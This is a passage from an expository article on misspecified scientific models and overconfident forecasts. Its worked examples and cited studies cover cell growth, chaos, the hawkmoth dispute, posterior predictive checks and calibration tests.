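where $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to a data point $y$, and the average E runs over data from the real process. When the measurement errors are normal and equally large, $\theta^*$ minimises the average squared gap between the model's curve and the true one at the measurement times. These are the least bad parameters of the wrong model.

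The standard error describes how far an estimate is likely to be from $\theta^*$, so it shrinks as data accumulate even if $\theta^*$ gives a poor forecast. White also derived a standard error, now known as the sandwich estimator, that remains valid when the model is wrong. It corrects the width of the interval but leaves the centre at 9 percent.

Bayesian methods have the same problem. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies simple models that stand in for slow calculations in quantum chemistry. The calculations have almost no random error, so nearly all of the mismatch comes from the simple model's form, and no single set of parameters matches every data point. With plenty of data, the posterior still shrinks to a point at the best compromise, so the parameter uncertainty vanishes even though the prediction errors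 remain.

A pseudo-true value also depends on when or where the data were collected. If the biologist had counted only in the first ten years, the best constant rate would have been 9.5 percent. Counts from years 10 to 30 would have given 8 percent.

The biologist could test for a slowdown by adding a term in $t^2$ to the fitted logarithm of the population. With counts this noisy, the biologist would need about 700 counts for an even chance of detecting the slowdown, but the forecast interval typically excludes the true value from about a dozen counts onwards. With 100 counts, the test has about a one in nine chance of detecting the slowdown, so the biologist will probably have a confident, wrong forecast and no statistical sign that it is wrong.

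### Simplifying a model until its parameters look certain

Browning and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated cells in a dish. The cells follow Richards growth, a more general version of the logistic equation:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = r\,u\left(1 - \left(\frac{u}{K}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The exponent $\beta$ determines how soon crowding slows growth. With $\beta = 1$, this is the logistic equation, and the growth rate per cell in a half-full dish is half that in a nearly empty one. The simulated cells have $\beta = 2$, so their growth rate per cell in a half-full dish is still three quarters of that in a nearly empty one. Their true $r$ is 1 per day.

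The team fitted the logistic equation to data from dishes with different starting densities. Every fit was excellent and gave a narrow interval for $r$. But the intervals from a dish that started at a tenth of its capacity and one that started at half did not overlap, and neither contained 1. A researcher comparing the two dishes would wrongly conclude that their cells grow at different rates.

Some algebra shows why the estimate depends on the starting density. For $\beta = 2$,

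$$1 - \left(\frac{u}{K}\right)^2 = \left(1 - \frac{u}{K}\right)\left(1 + \frac{u}{K}\right)$$

At any given density, the cells therefore grow like logistic cells with a rate of $1 + u/K$ instead of 1. A logistic fit gives roughly the average of this rate over the densities in the data. The average is between 1.1 and 2 for the dish that starts at a tenth of capacity, and between 1.5 and 2 for the one that starts at half capacity.

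If a researcher uses the estimate from the half-full dish to forecast growth in a thinly seeded one, the forecast time for the cells to grow from 1 percent to 10 percent of capacity will be at most about 1.6 days, but the real cells take 2.3 days.

The researcher may have chosen the logistic equation precisely because the Richards parameters were so uncertain. Suppose the data show clearly that cells in a half-full dish grow at 0.75 per day. Many pairs of parameters agree with that:

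| $\beta$ | Value of $r$ that gives 0.75 per day at half capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 |

Measurements at higher densities narrow the range of plausible values, but with noisy data, a ridge of combinations of $r$ and $\beta$ still fits about equally well. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 selects one point on that ridge. This makes the estimate of $r$ precise, but it is right only if $\beta$ really is 1.

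When Browning and colleagues also estimated $\beta$, the range for $r$ from the half-full dish became about ten times wider and included the true value. That wide range is reasonable because the dish never contained thinly spread cells, so its data contain little information about how such cells grow. The logistic fit seemed to measure their growth rate only because the equation assumes a fixed relationship between growth at low and high densities.

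Whether the simplification does any harm depends on the forecast. The logistic equation would still predict the final density well, because the measurements continue until the cells fill the dish.

### More data from the same dish

In another simulation, Browning and colleagues tested whether more data would improve the estimates. This time the cells follow logistic growth at every location, with $r = 1$, but they also move. An imaginary experimenter scrapes a strip of cells from the middle of each of two dishes, clearing 40 percent of the width in one and 20 percent in the other. Both dishes start with the same total number of cells. The experimenter records only the average density and fits the logistic equation to it.

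| Measurements at each time | Estimated $r$, 40% cleared | Estimated $r$, 20% cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.673 (0.648–0.699) | 0.895 (0.868–0.920) |
| 50 | 0.690 (0.682–0.699) | 0.918 (0.909–0.927) |
| 200 | 0.693 (0.689–0.697) | 0.913 (0.909–0.918) |

The estimates of $r$ are too low because the cells are more crowded than the average density suggests. In the first dish, they all start in 60 percent of the space, so they grow more slowly than they would if they were spread evenly over the whole dish, as the logistic equation assumes. Fitting that equation to the slower growth gives a lower $r$.

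Increasing the number of measurements at each time from 5 to 200 made the first dish's interval about six times narrower but barely moved the estimate. The true value was 13 times as far from the estimate as the interval's edge was with 5 measurements, and 70 times as far with 200.

The disagreement between the dishes shows that something is wrong, but an experimenter with only one dish would not see it. When Browning and colleagues replaced the logistic crowding term with a flexible function, the intervals were wider and contained the true value.

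They found similar errors when the equation left out a change over time. In a third simulation, the cells took a few days to settle and at first spread at about a tenth of their final rate. A model with a constant rate of spread matched the average density and the position of the advancing edge of cells fairly closely, but its estimates of the growth rate and the final rate of spread were precise but wrong. Checking the residuals would probably have exposed the problem, while a glance at the fitted curves might not have.

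### A good peak forecast with poor intervals

A misspecified model can still forecast some quantities well. Varner showed this with the blood-clotting model, in which ten fitted rate constants could compensate for one another. In a new test, Varner changed six of the other rate constants by 30 percent, generated data, and then fitted the same ten constants with those six back at their original values. The equations had the right form, but fixing a parameter at the wrong value, like $\beta$ in the cell example, is enough to make a model misspecified. No values of the ten fitted constants could reproduce the data exactly.

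Fitting the ten constants compensated for much of the error in the equations. Under conditions not used in the fit, the ensemble's average forecast of peak thrombin was within 4 to 6 percent of the true value, about as accurate as with the correct model. But the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true thrombin level at only 31 to 48 percent of time points.

The wrong constants cause only part of the shortfall from 95 percent. When Varner repeated the test of the correct model five times with fresh noise, its intervals covered the truth at 87 to 90 percent of time points on average, because the ensemble is a collection of well-fitting parameter sets and not a posterior. The wrong model's coverage should therefore be compared with a little under 90 percent. The drop is still large, but Varner describes only one set of changes to the six constants, and others might lower coverage more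 or less.

The misspecified model predicted the peaks accurately, but its intervals often missed the true values because they were narrow and the timing was off. The model started the clotting burst 5 to 9 percent too late. While thrombin is rising steeply, even a short delay puts the forecast level far from the true one.

The misspecified model predicted the total amount of thrombin over time to within 2.5 percent, whereas the correct model overestimated it by 4 to 7 percent. The misspecified model probably did better by luck, with one error offsetting another. A modeller who checked only the peak and the total would have had no reason to doubt the intervals.

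### Neural networks that match the sampled points

A neural network might seem to avoid the problem, because the modeller doesn't have to choose the form of the equations. In a neural differential equation, a network takes the place of the right-hand side,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mathcal{N}(x;\theta)$$

and training adjusts its parameters until simulated trajectories match the data. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, found that such a network can match the sampled points without learning the continuous process between them.

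Their simplest example is a frictionless oscillator, $dx/dt = y$ and $dy/dt = -x$, measured every 0.1 time units. Its state moves around a circle for ever. They trained a simple linear network using Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the state. Each step follows a tangent to the circle, so even with the correct equations the simulation drifts outwards by about 0.5 percent per step.

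To reach the next data point, the network has to learn an inward pull that cancels the drift. The equations that match the data exactly are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.050\,x + 0.998\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -0.998\,x - 0.050\,y$$

These equations describe an oscillator with friction that loses half its swing every 14 time units, or a little over two cycles. With time steps of 0.1, the friction and the numerical error cancel, and a free run matches the data indefinitely. With smaller steps, which should be more accurate, the numerical error shrinks but the false friction remains, so the swing dies away.

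Krishnapriyan and colleagues use this as a test. They run the trained network with smaller and smaller steps and check that the error does not rise. They applied the test to a pendulum, a version of the pendulum that is harder to solve numerically, a predator-prey model, and a swirling fluid. Networks trained with Euler's method failed every time, while those trained with fourth-order Runge–Kutta always passed, because that method's own error is tiny at these step lengths. In the oscillator example, that error changes the learned equations by less than one part in a million.

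The false friction matters to anyone who needs values between the forecasts or wants to know whether the real system has friction, but not to someone who only wants forecasts every 0.1 time units. Passing the test shows that the network has learned some continuous process, but not necessarily the true equations. Krishnapriyan and colleagues left out chaotic systems, where a small remaining error in the equations soon changes the trajectory.

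### The hawkmoth dispute

Philosophers and climate researchers disagree about how much harm such small errors usually do. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that even the slightest error in the equations of a nonlinear model can make its probability forecasts unfit for decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting point grows until it ruins the forecast.

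Their main example is an imaginary pond. The state $x$ is the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and each step is a week. A forecaster uses the logistic map,

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

while the fish actually follow

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9 \times 4x_t(1 - x_t) + 0.1 \times \tfrac{16}{5}\,x_t\left(1 - 2x_t^2 + x_t^3\right)$$

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one step from the same state. If the pond starts 30 percent full, their forecasts stay within 0.03 of each other for six weeks. By week ten, the forecaster's rule has the pond 4 percent full, while the true rule has it 35 percent full.

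Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from 1,024 starting points close to the true one. The two ensembles overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. The researchers then repeated the test from 2,048 randomly chosen states. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities agreed with the correct ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half of the cases, the two ensembles were about as far apart as in the first example.

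They also imagined a casino that takes bets on the fish, with odds based on the forecaster's four-week probabilities. Nine gamblers each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes whose forecast probabilities fell within a particular range. The gamblers had no information that the casino lacked, but after 2,500 rounds seven of them had at least ten times the money they started with. In 2,048 repetitions, most casinos that started with a million pounds went bust within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

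The casino loses so quickly because small errors in low probabilities are expensive. If the forecast gives an outcome a 1 in 1,000 chance and the true chance is 1 in 20, each pound bet on it returns 50 pounds on average.

The pond example shows that a small structural error can produce forecasts that are confident and wrong, and often does for this pair of rules. The cause is mostly ordinary chaos. The logistic map doubles a small gap about once a week on average, so after eight weeks a gap of 0.005 grows to the size of the whole range. An error of 0.005 in the starting point would make the forecast about as wrong.

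The forecaster's ensemble allows for error in the starting point but not in the rule. Since both errors grow at about the same rate, the two ensembles separate only if the error in the rule is large compared with the initial spread. If the fish counts had been much less accurate, both forecasts for week eight would have been vague and would have overlapped.

Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the problem is general. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations only slightly deforms its whole set of trajectories. Most systems that move continuously on a two-dimensional surface have this property. It is less common in higher dimensions, and in 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems have no structurally stable system anywhere near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume a nonlinear model is structurally unstable unless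 they can show otherwise. They admit that the last step of the argument, from instability to diverging probability forecasts, is plausible but has no rigorous proof.

Winsberg and Goodwin object to the general argument, which they take to be aimed at climate modelling, in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016). Winsberg also highlights the argument's demand about the burden of proof in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), by Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, accepts that model errors can sometimes destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but questions how common this is. It argues that a lack of structural stability doesn't imply large or typical errors, and that modellers need to examine each case.

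A structurally unstable model can still forecast accurately over a limited time. The equations of a frictionless pendulum are structurally unstable because any friction at all eventually brings the pendulum to rest. But if friction reduces the swing by 0.01 percent each time, a forecast that ignores friction overestimates the swing by only 1 percent after 100 swings. Structural stability concerns the pattern of trajectories over unlimited time and doesn't measure how large the error will be by a given date.

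Structural stability does not guarantee a good forecast either. Arnold's cat map, a chaotic rule that repeatedly stretches a square and reassembles the pieces, is structurally stable. If the rule changes slightly, each trajectory under the old rule still has one under the new rule that stays close to it forever, but the two generally start from slightly different points. When they start from the same point, the old and new trajectories separate exponentially, much as they do in the pond.

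*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* also argues that a small one-step error is weak evidence that two models are close. An error of 0.005 a week, for example, is small for a two-week forecast of the fish but large for an eight-week one.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail. They restate their claim to say that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, an error in its structure limits its probability forecasts in principle. Part of the disagreement may come from the term "hawkmoth effect". *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that people sometimes use it loosely for the combination of structural error and structural instability. The pond example shows that this combination can ruin a forecast, but not that it usually does. The critics are right that instability alone doesn't establish the stronger claim, but their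 argument doesn't show that any particular climate model is safe from this problem.

The long-run range of states may be easier to forecast than the state in a given week. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two fish ensembles looked similar again, because each had spread over nearly the whole range. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this, and the logistic map supports their caution. Raising its coefficient $a$ from 3.82 to 3.84 changes one-step predictions by at most 0.005, the same maximum as in the pond, but replaces chaos with a three-week cycle.

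Forecasters can check whether a model predicts well despite imperfect equations if they have a long record of its past forecasts. Meteorologists have checked enough weather forecasts to know that those for the next few days are usually good. No such record exists for the detailed British climate projections that Frigg and colleagues criticise, which included the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They criticise only this level of detail, and say explicitly that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which is supported by basic physics and observations.

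## What the spread of trajectories can reveal about a model

A forecaster can run a fitted model over the past as well as into the future. If most runs from the start of the record look nothing like what happened, the record is improbable under that model, which supports any rival model that makes it more probable. Runs into the future are weaker evidence because there are no observations yet to compare them with.

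### Replaying the record

Suppose that rain and evaporation shift the level of a lake by about 1 centimetre a week at random, and that the outflow removes a tenth of any departure from the average level. If $x_t$ is the departure in week $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random shock, then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

A hydrologist with 400 weekly measurements compares this equation, which happens to be the true one, with a model that leaves out the outflow:

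$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The model's one-step predictions are almost equally good with and without the outflow. It typically explains 81 percent of the variance in next week's level with the outflow and 80 percent without it.

The hydrologist then starts many runs of each model at the average level and adds fresh shocks every week. Suppose the real lake never strayed more than 8 centimetres from its average. About nine in ten runs with the outflow also stay within 8 centimetres for all 400 weeks, but only about one in 900 runs without it do. The likelihood ratio for this feature of the record is

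$$\frac{P(\text{stays within 8 cm} \mid \text{outflow})}{P(\text{stays within 8 cm} \mid \text{no outflow})} \approx \frac{0.9}{1/900} \approx 800$$

A hydrologist who thought the two models equally plausible beforehand should now favour the one with the outflow by about 800 to 1. The comparison is necessary because any exact sequence of 400 levels is extremely improbable, even under the true equation. A low probability counts against a model only if another plausible model gives the same sequence a higher probability.

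It may seem odd that a model can predict each week so well and still make the whole record improbable. The probability of a record is a product of one-step predictions:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid M) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M)$$

Leaving out the outflow makes the average squared error only 5.26 percent larger, which lowers the model's likelihood by about 2.5 percent each week. Over 400 weeks, these reductions compound to a factor of $1.0526^{200}$, or about 28,000. (The replay gave a smaller ratio because it used only one feature of the record.) The one-step predictions already contained this evidence, but it is hard to see in a comparison of 80 percent with 81. The replay makes it clear and also suggests the model's fault, which is that nothing in it pulls the level back.

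For a fair replay, as for a fair forecast, the hydrologist has to draw the coefficients jointly, add shocks and measurement error, and feed in any outside influences that the model doesn't simulate. It also helps to choose the features before looking at the runs, because out of a hundred features, a few will look odd by chance even if the model is right.

Suppose the hydrologist now runs both models 400 weeks beyond the record. By the end, the 95 percent range extends about 4.5 centimetres either side of the average in the model with the outflow and about 40 centimetres in the model without it. The wider range would be correct for a lake with no outflow, so it is evidence of a fault only when combined with something else the hydrologist knows, for example that the lake has spilled over its banks at 20 centimetres for centuries.

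A model's trajectories can also reproduce the past well and still diverge afterwards. This happened with the logistic equation in the example of the two ceilings, even though it was the true equation.

### Why one-step scores flatter a model

The lake model without outflow is a persistence forecast, which means its best prediction for next week's level is this week's level. If $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive measurements, persistence explains a fraction $2\rho - 1$ of the variance, while the best linear prediction from the last value explains $\rho^2$. For weekly lake levels, $\rho$ is 0.9, which gives the 80 and 81 percent above. If the hydrologist measures the lake every day, $\rho$ rises to 0.985 and both scores round to 97.0 percent. The scores rise only because the measurements are closer together.

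Persistence is therefore the benchmark, and it can be hard to beat. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* mentions wild animal populations for which the most accurate forecast was the most recent observation. At the lake, the true model's squared error is lower than that of persistence by 5 percent one week ahead and by 44 percent twenty weeks ahead, so the longer horizon is a much better test.

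In a free run, the model predicts without recent measurements. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* calls one-step prediction "close to useless for model validation", because even poor models can score well. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) compares three models of an oscillator whose restoring force is not proportional to its displacement. The mean squared errors were 16 to 17 times as large in free runs as in one-step prediction. Two models differed by 0.02 percent in their one-step errors but by 7 percent in their free-run errors.

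Free runs can also show that a model has too many parameters. *A Bird's Eye View* points out that a model with as many adjustable coefficients as data points can reduce its one-step errors to exactly zero by fitting the noise. Such a model often passes the standard tests for leftover correlations in the one-step residuals, but it will usually be unstable when run on its own output.

However, fitting a model to free runs is computationally harder. When the coefficients enter the equations linearly, a computer can solve directly for the single best one-step fit, whereas a search for the best free-run fit can get stuck at a poor solution. Modellers therefore often estimate coefficients with one-step errors and validate the model with free runs. *Grammar-based Representation and Identification of Dynamical Systems* (2018) estimates the coefficients from one-step errors, then scores each candidate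 model on both one-step and free-run errors.

### Posterior predictive checks

Bayesian statisticians have a general version of the replay, the posterior predictive check:

1. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior distribution.
2. Simulate an artificial record of the same length as the real one, with shocks and measurement noise.
3. Calculate a diagnostic from it, such as the largest value or the number of peaks.
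4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of artificial records whose diagnostic is at least as large as that of the real record.

That share is the check's p-value. A value near 0 or 1 means the real record would be unusual among the records the model simulates.

The check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to judge it. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) explains that this makes the check conservative, meaning that its p-values cluster away from 0 and 1, so it can miss a misspecified model. In an extreme case, it can never detect a problem. Suppose someone fits the mean of a normal distribution with a flat prior and uses the sample mean as the diagnostic. The fit centers the simulated means on the real one, so they scatter evenly around it and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data look like.

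The remedy is a holdout check, in which the modeller fits the model to one part of the data and compares its simulations with the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) states that under standard conditions this version is calibrated, so a correct model gets a p-value below 0.05 about 5 percent of the time. The fit is less precise, however, because it uses less data. If there are too few data to split, the modeller can at least choose a diagnostic that the fitting didn't adjust. For a model fitted to one-step errors, the range of the state over the whole record is a good choice.

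### The quantile test

A forecaster who issues many forecasts with ranges can check all of them at once. The forecaster finds each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted for it:

$$u_t = F_t(y_t)$$

where $F_t(y)$ is the forecast probability of a value no larger than $y$. With an ensemble, $u_t$ is simply the share of trajectories below the observation. If the forecasts are right, an observation is as likely to land between the 0th and 10th percentiles as between the 40th and 50th, so a histogram of the percentiles is flat.

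Wu and Griffin (2026) explain the other shapes in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump because too many observations land near the middle. Forecasts that are too narrow produce a U because too many land at the extremes. Biased forecasts produce a slope.

The shape also measures how much likelihood the forecasts lose. If $g_t$ is the true density of the outcome, $f_t$ the forecast density and $\pi_t$ the density of the percentiles, then

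$$\mathrm{E}[\log \pi_t(u_t)] = \mathrm{E}[\log g_t(y_t) - \log f_t(y_t)]$$

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the log-likelihood of the true distribution exceeds that of the forecast, and it is zero only if the histogram is flat. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution and the forecasts have the right centre but half the right standard deviation. A third of outcomes then fall outside the forecast's 95 percent range, and each observation multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution by 2.2 on average. Ten independent observations multiply it by about 3,200.

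The percentiles of one-step forecasts should form a flat histogram, but they should also be independent of one another and of anything the forecaster knew. In the lake example, the model without the outflow gives weekly forecasts with a flat histogram, because the fit has adjusted the size of the shocks to match the errors. The correlation between consecutive errors is only −0.05, about the size of its standard error with 400 weeks of data. But the errors have a correlation of −0.22 with the current level, more than four standard errors from zero. After a high week, the next observation tends to land low in its predicted distribution.

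Longer forecasts make the fault obvious. When the model leaves out the outflow, 87 percent of the actual levels fifty weeks ahead fall in the middle half of the predicted distribution, so the histogram has a tall hump.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves that, for forecasts that use only the series' own past, percentiles are uniform and independent if and only if the forecast is the true distribution given that past. A forecast that passes this test may still be less accurate than one that uses other information. Someone with a rain gauge, for example, could predict the lake's level more sharply than the true equation does from past levels alone.

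The test also has practical limits. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that formal tests of uniformity are often too strict to be useful for comparing models, since no real forecast is perfectly calibrated. It adds that forecasts made on the same date tend to share their errors. Forecasts for overlapping periods do too, even if the model is right, because one unusual year affects all of them. Small ensembles make the percentiles coarse. Weather services typically run 20 to 50 simulations, according to *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), and with 20 the observation can fall in only 21 positions.

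### Forecasting the end of the record: hares and lynx

A modeller can test long forecasts by fitting the model to the early part of the record, running an ensemble through the rest, and comparing the forecasts with the recorded data. Frank (2022) did this in *Optimizing differential equations to fit data and predict outcomes*, using 91 years of data on populations of hares and the lynx that eat them.

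Frank smoothed the logarithms of the counts and fitted six models to years 0 to 60. Three used a simple system of equations, and three used neural networks for the rates of change. Within each group, one model had only the two animal populations as variables, and the others added one or two hidden variables for unobserved influences. For each model, Frank then drew 30 parameter sets from an approximate posterior and ran the model to year 90 with each set.

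| Model | Parameters | Fit to years 0–60 | Trajectories in years 60–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, 2 variables | 6 | poor | close together, but peaks at the wrong times |
| Equations, 3 variables | 12 | intermediate | moderate spread, fairly good timing |
| Equations, 4 variables | 20 | close | widely scattered |
| Network, 2 variables | 102 | intermediate | moderate spread, fairly good timing |
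| Network, 3 variables | 143 | close | fairly scattered, mostly inaccurate |
| Network, 4 variables | 184 | close | fairly scattered, mostly inaccurate |

The smallest model is underfitted. It can't follow the data at any parameter values, but the data still constrain its few parameters tightly, so its trajectories are all similar and all wrong. The four-variable equations are overfitted. They follow the early data closely, including the fluctuations, but parameter sets that fit equally well then produce diverging trajectories. This spread is a warning of overfitting even before year 61. The smallest model's narrow spread gives no warning of its underfitting, but its poor fit to the early years does.

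Parameter counts would not have predicted these results. The two-variable network has 102 parameters and was one of the two best models, while the four-variable equations have 20 and produced widely scattered trajectories.

The example uses one record with one cut, and Frank judged the forecasts by eye. The trajectories include no random shocks, so even the best model's bundle understates the range of likely futures. Frank calls the posterior a rough estimate. The example illustrates the patterns well but can't show how reliably they identify a bad model.

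With more forecasts, a modeller can replace the eye with a calculation. If the real outcome behaves like one more draw from an ensemble of $m$ trajectories, then

$$\text{mean squared error of the ensemble average} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) \times \text{variance of the ensemble}$$

With 30 trajectories, the typical error should be about 2 percent larger than the typical spread. If the error is twice as large as the spread, the spread is much too small.

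One long forecast is not enough to compare a model's error with its spread. An error in a growth rate biases every year's forecast in the same direction, so thirty yearly errors may contain little more information than one. Modellers therefore refit the model at many dates, each time using only the data available by then. Even with 20 independent forecasts, the ratio of error to spread has a standard error of about 16 percent.

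### Good and bad fits to a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, a free run from the right model soon leaves the real trajectory, so a point-by-point comparison will eventually condemn every model. A tutorial, PySINDy's *Evaluating a SINDy model*, shows how to compare models anyway. PySINDy is software that looks for equations of motion by choosing a few terms from a list of candidates. The tutorial applies it to the Lorenz system, the small model of heat convection, and fits three models to progressively less data. These are their versions of the second of the three equations:

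| Fit | Rate of change of $y$ |
|---|---|
| True | $28x - y - xz$ |
| Good | $27.1x - 0.8y - 1.0xz$ |
| So-so | $1.2 + 20.3x + 0.4y - 0.8xz$ |
| Bad | eight terms, including $-15.4x$ |

The true system has seven terms and the bad fit has 26. With real data, the modeller doesn't know the true equations and has to rely on the models' behaviour.

The good model's predictions of the instantaneous rate of change explain 99.98 percent of the variation. But when the good and so-so models run freely, both follow the true trajectory for a while and then diverge from it. The bad model becomes so hard to simulate that the tutorial omits its run. Its trajectory may be heading to infinity, which the real system's never does.

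The tutorial separates the two models that do run by comparing where their trajectories spend their time. It estimates the true data's probability density, which is high in regions the system visits often, and sums the logarithm of this density along each simulated trajectory. The good model scores 68 units below the true data, and the so-so model scores 246 units below.

These scores rank the models, but they are not proper likelihood ratios because neighbouring points on a trajectory are far from independent. They also favour the true data, because the density was estimated from those same points. A new run of the exact Lorenz equations would probably also score a few units below zero, and its score would be a better baseline than zero.

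A similar method works for ecological or economic cycles. A model can get the length and height of a cycle right but its timing wrong by a year or two, and it then scores worse than a flat line when compared with the data point by point. Comparing the lengths and heights directly avoids this problem.

### When a wrong model beats the right one

Point-by-point comparison can also spoil the fitting. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, generated data from ecological models with noisy, nonlinear dynamics and then fitted the correct equations to them with MCMC. The parameter estimates were often far from the true values, and the forecasts were poor. A model-free method gave the best short-term forecasts. It finds past stretches of the record that resemble the present one and predicts from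 what followed them, without using equations for the population.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, blame the fitting method. They repeated the test with the logistic map at $a = 3.7$, which is chaotic, with random shocks of 0.5 percent per step and measurement errors of 20 percent. At this setting, chaos amplifies such shocks to the size of the whole range in roughly a dozen steps. After that, the true model's run and the real population are like two independent draws from the same distribution. If each has variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has a standard deviation of

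$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

A flat line at the average misses the real population by only $\sigma$. Over a long record, the fitting method therefore selects a smaller coefficient that makes the population settle down, and it treats the real swings as measurement error.

To fix this, they cut the 50 observations into ten pieces of five, gave each piece its own unknown starting value, and fit one set of coefficients to all ten pieces. Within five steps, chaos has little time to amplify small errors. Across 50 artificial data sets, the estimates of $a$ were almost unbiased, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those from the true coefficients.

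Hartig and Dormann also conclude that the refitted model beats the model-free methods at short range. This conclusion has weaker support, because they compared their errors with Perretti and colleagues' published figures instead of running those methods themselves. They tested only one of the four population models and expect the others to behave similarly. Their forecasts also started from the true population size, which an ecologist with 20 percent measurement error would not know. But the test shows that the original failure came at least partly from the estimation, and that a correct equation can forecast well once it is fitted properly.

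The dispute shows why a model check should compare consecutive counts as well as the variance of the counts. The faulty fit would pass a check on variance, because extra measurement error makes up for the missing swings, but it would fail a check on consecutive counts. These tend to alternate between high and low in the real data but are almost unrelated in the fitted model. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* argues for keeping the equations on the related grounds that Bayesian model checks can warn that a forecast is likely to fail, whereas the reliability of model-free forecasts is unknown. The claim about model-free forecasts is too strong, because anyone can test a model-free method on the last part of the record.

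Later work has brought model-based and model-free forecasting closer together. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) replaces some of a model's equations with model-free forecasts and reports more robust parameter estimates and better short-term predictions. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) notes that methods without built-in physics do well on chaotic systems given enough data, but that few studies had systematically compared them with physics-based methods on the same data.

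### False alarms

A wide spread can come from limited data. In that case the trajectories stay close to the record and separate only after it ends, as they did with the two ceilings. More data of the right kind will narrow the spread, and changing the equations won't help.

A wide spread can also come from drawing the coefficients independently, as in the example of birth and death rates. This problem is easier to mistake for a faulty equation because the trajectories miss the past as well as the future, even though the equation is correct. If simulations fail to reproduce the past, a forecaster should check that the draws preserve the correlations between coefficients before concluding that the equations are wrong.

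Sometimes a wide spread of trajectories comes from a fault in the sampler. In *Bayesian Model of Planetary Motion*, Margossian and Gelman simulated 40 noisy positions of a planet orbiting a star and tried to recover a single unknown, the strength of gravity, whose true value was 1. They ran eight separate MCMC walks. Some settled near 1 within a couple of seconds, but others got stuck at much larger values, and the slowest took more than eight hours. The average over all eight was 10.5. Pooling the walks would give an ensemble of wildly different orbits even though the model is exactly right. When they plotted each walk's predictions separately, only the walks near 1 matched the data. If the data couldn't determine the strength of gravity, the predictions from every walk would have matched well.

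A wide spread may mean that the system itself is unstable. *How chaotic is chaos?* solves the Lorenz equations twice, once with a coefficient of 10 and once with 10.000000000000001. The two trajectories separate completely by about time 45. No realistic measurement could distinguish those coefficients, so any ensemble that reflects the uncertainty has to spread over the whole attractor by then. The attractor's shape and long-run averages stay predictable, so modellers should compare those with the record.

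### Narrow and wrong

A narrow spread shows that the plausible versions of a model make similar predictions, but those predictions can all be wrong, as they were for Frank's smallest model. If the equations are wrong, more data usually shrink the interval around the wrong value. Stable equations make it easier for predictions to be similar but wrong, because they pull every trajectory toward the same end state whether or not the real system is heading there.

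Running several different models and treating their disagreement as a measure of the error helps, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share. If model $k$ forecasts $f_k = y + c + e_k$, where $y$ is the truth, $c$ the shared error and $e_k$ the model's own error, then $c$ cancels out of every difference between models. For example, five epidemic models that all assume people won't change their behaviour may all be wrong even if they agree closely.

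In *When precision exceeds fidelity*, Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real data on the motion of gas around the black hole at the centre of the galaxy NGC 4697 to estimate the black hole's mass. They used five models of how the galaxy's stars are distributed. The resulting estimates differed by 2 to 20 times as much as their statistical margins allowed, so any one model alone would have made the mass seem far too certain.

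All five also assumed that the gas grows dimmer exponentially with distance from the centre. The team worked out how this simplification affected each model. If $\delta$ is the resulting mismatch with the data and $a_k$ is the response of model $k$'s estimate to it, then, in simplified form,

$$\text{shift in the average} = \bar a\,\delta, \qquad \text{contribution to the differences} = (a_k - \bar a)\,\delta$$

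where $\bar a$ is the average response. If all the models respond equally, the differences between them are zero however large the mistake is.

The assumption made three of the models overestimate the mass by about 22, 24 and 66 percent in the less detailed of two observations. The average of their estimates (on a logarithmic scale) was about 36 percent too high. The differences between these errors added to the spread, which fell by about two thirds after the correction, but the spread couldn't reveal the error the three models shared. The team found that error by refitting the gas with a free-form brightness pattern. After the correction, each of the three models also gave consistent masses for the two observations, which supports the diagnosis. The team did not correct other assumptions that all five models share, such as gas moving in circles in a thin disc, so the remaining spread may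 still understate the error.

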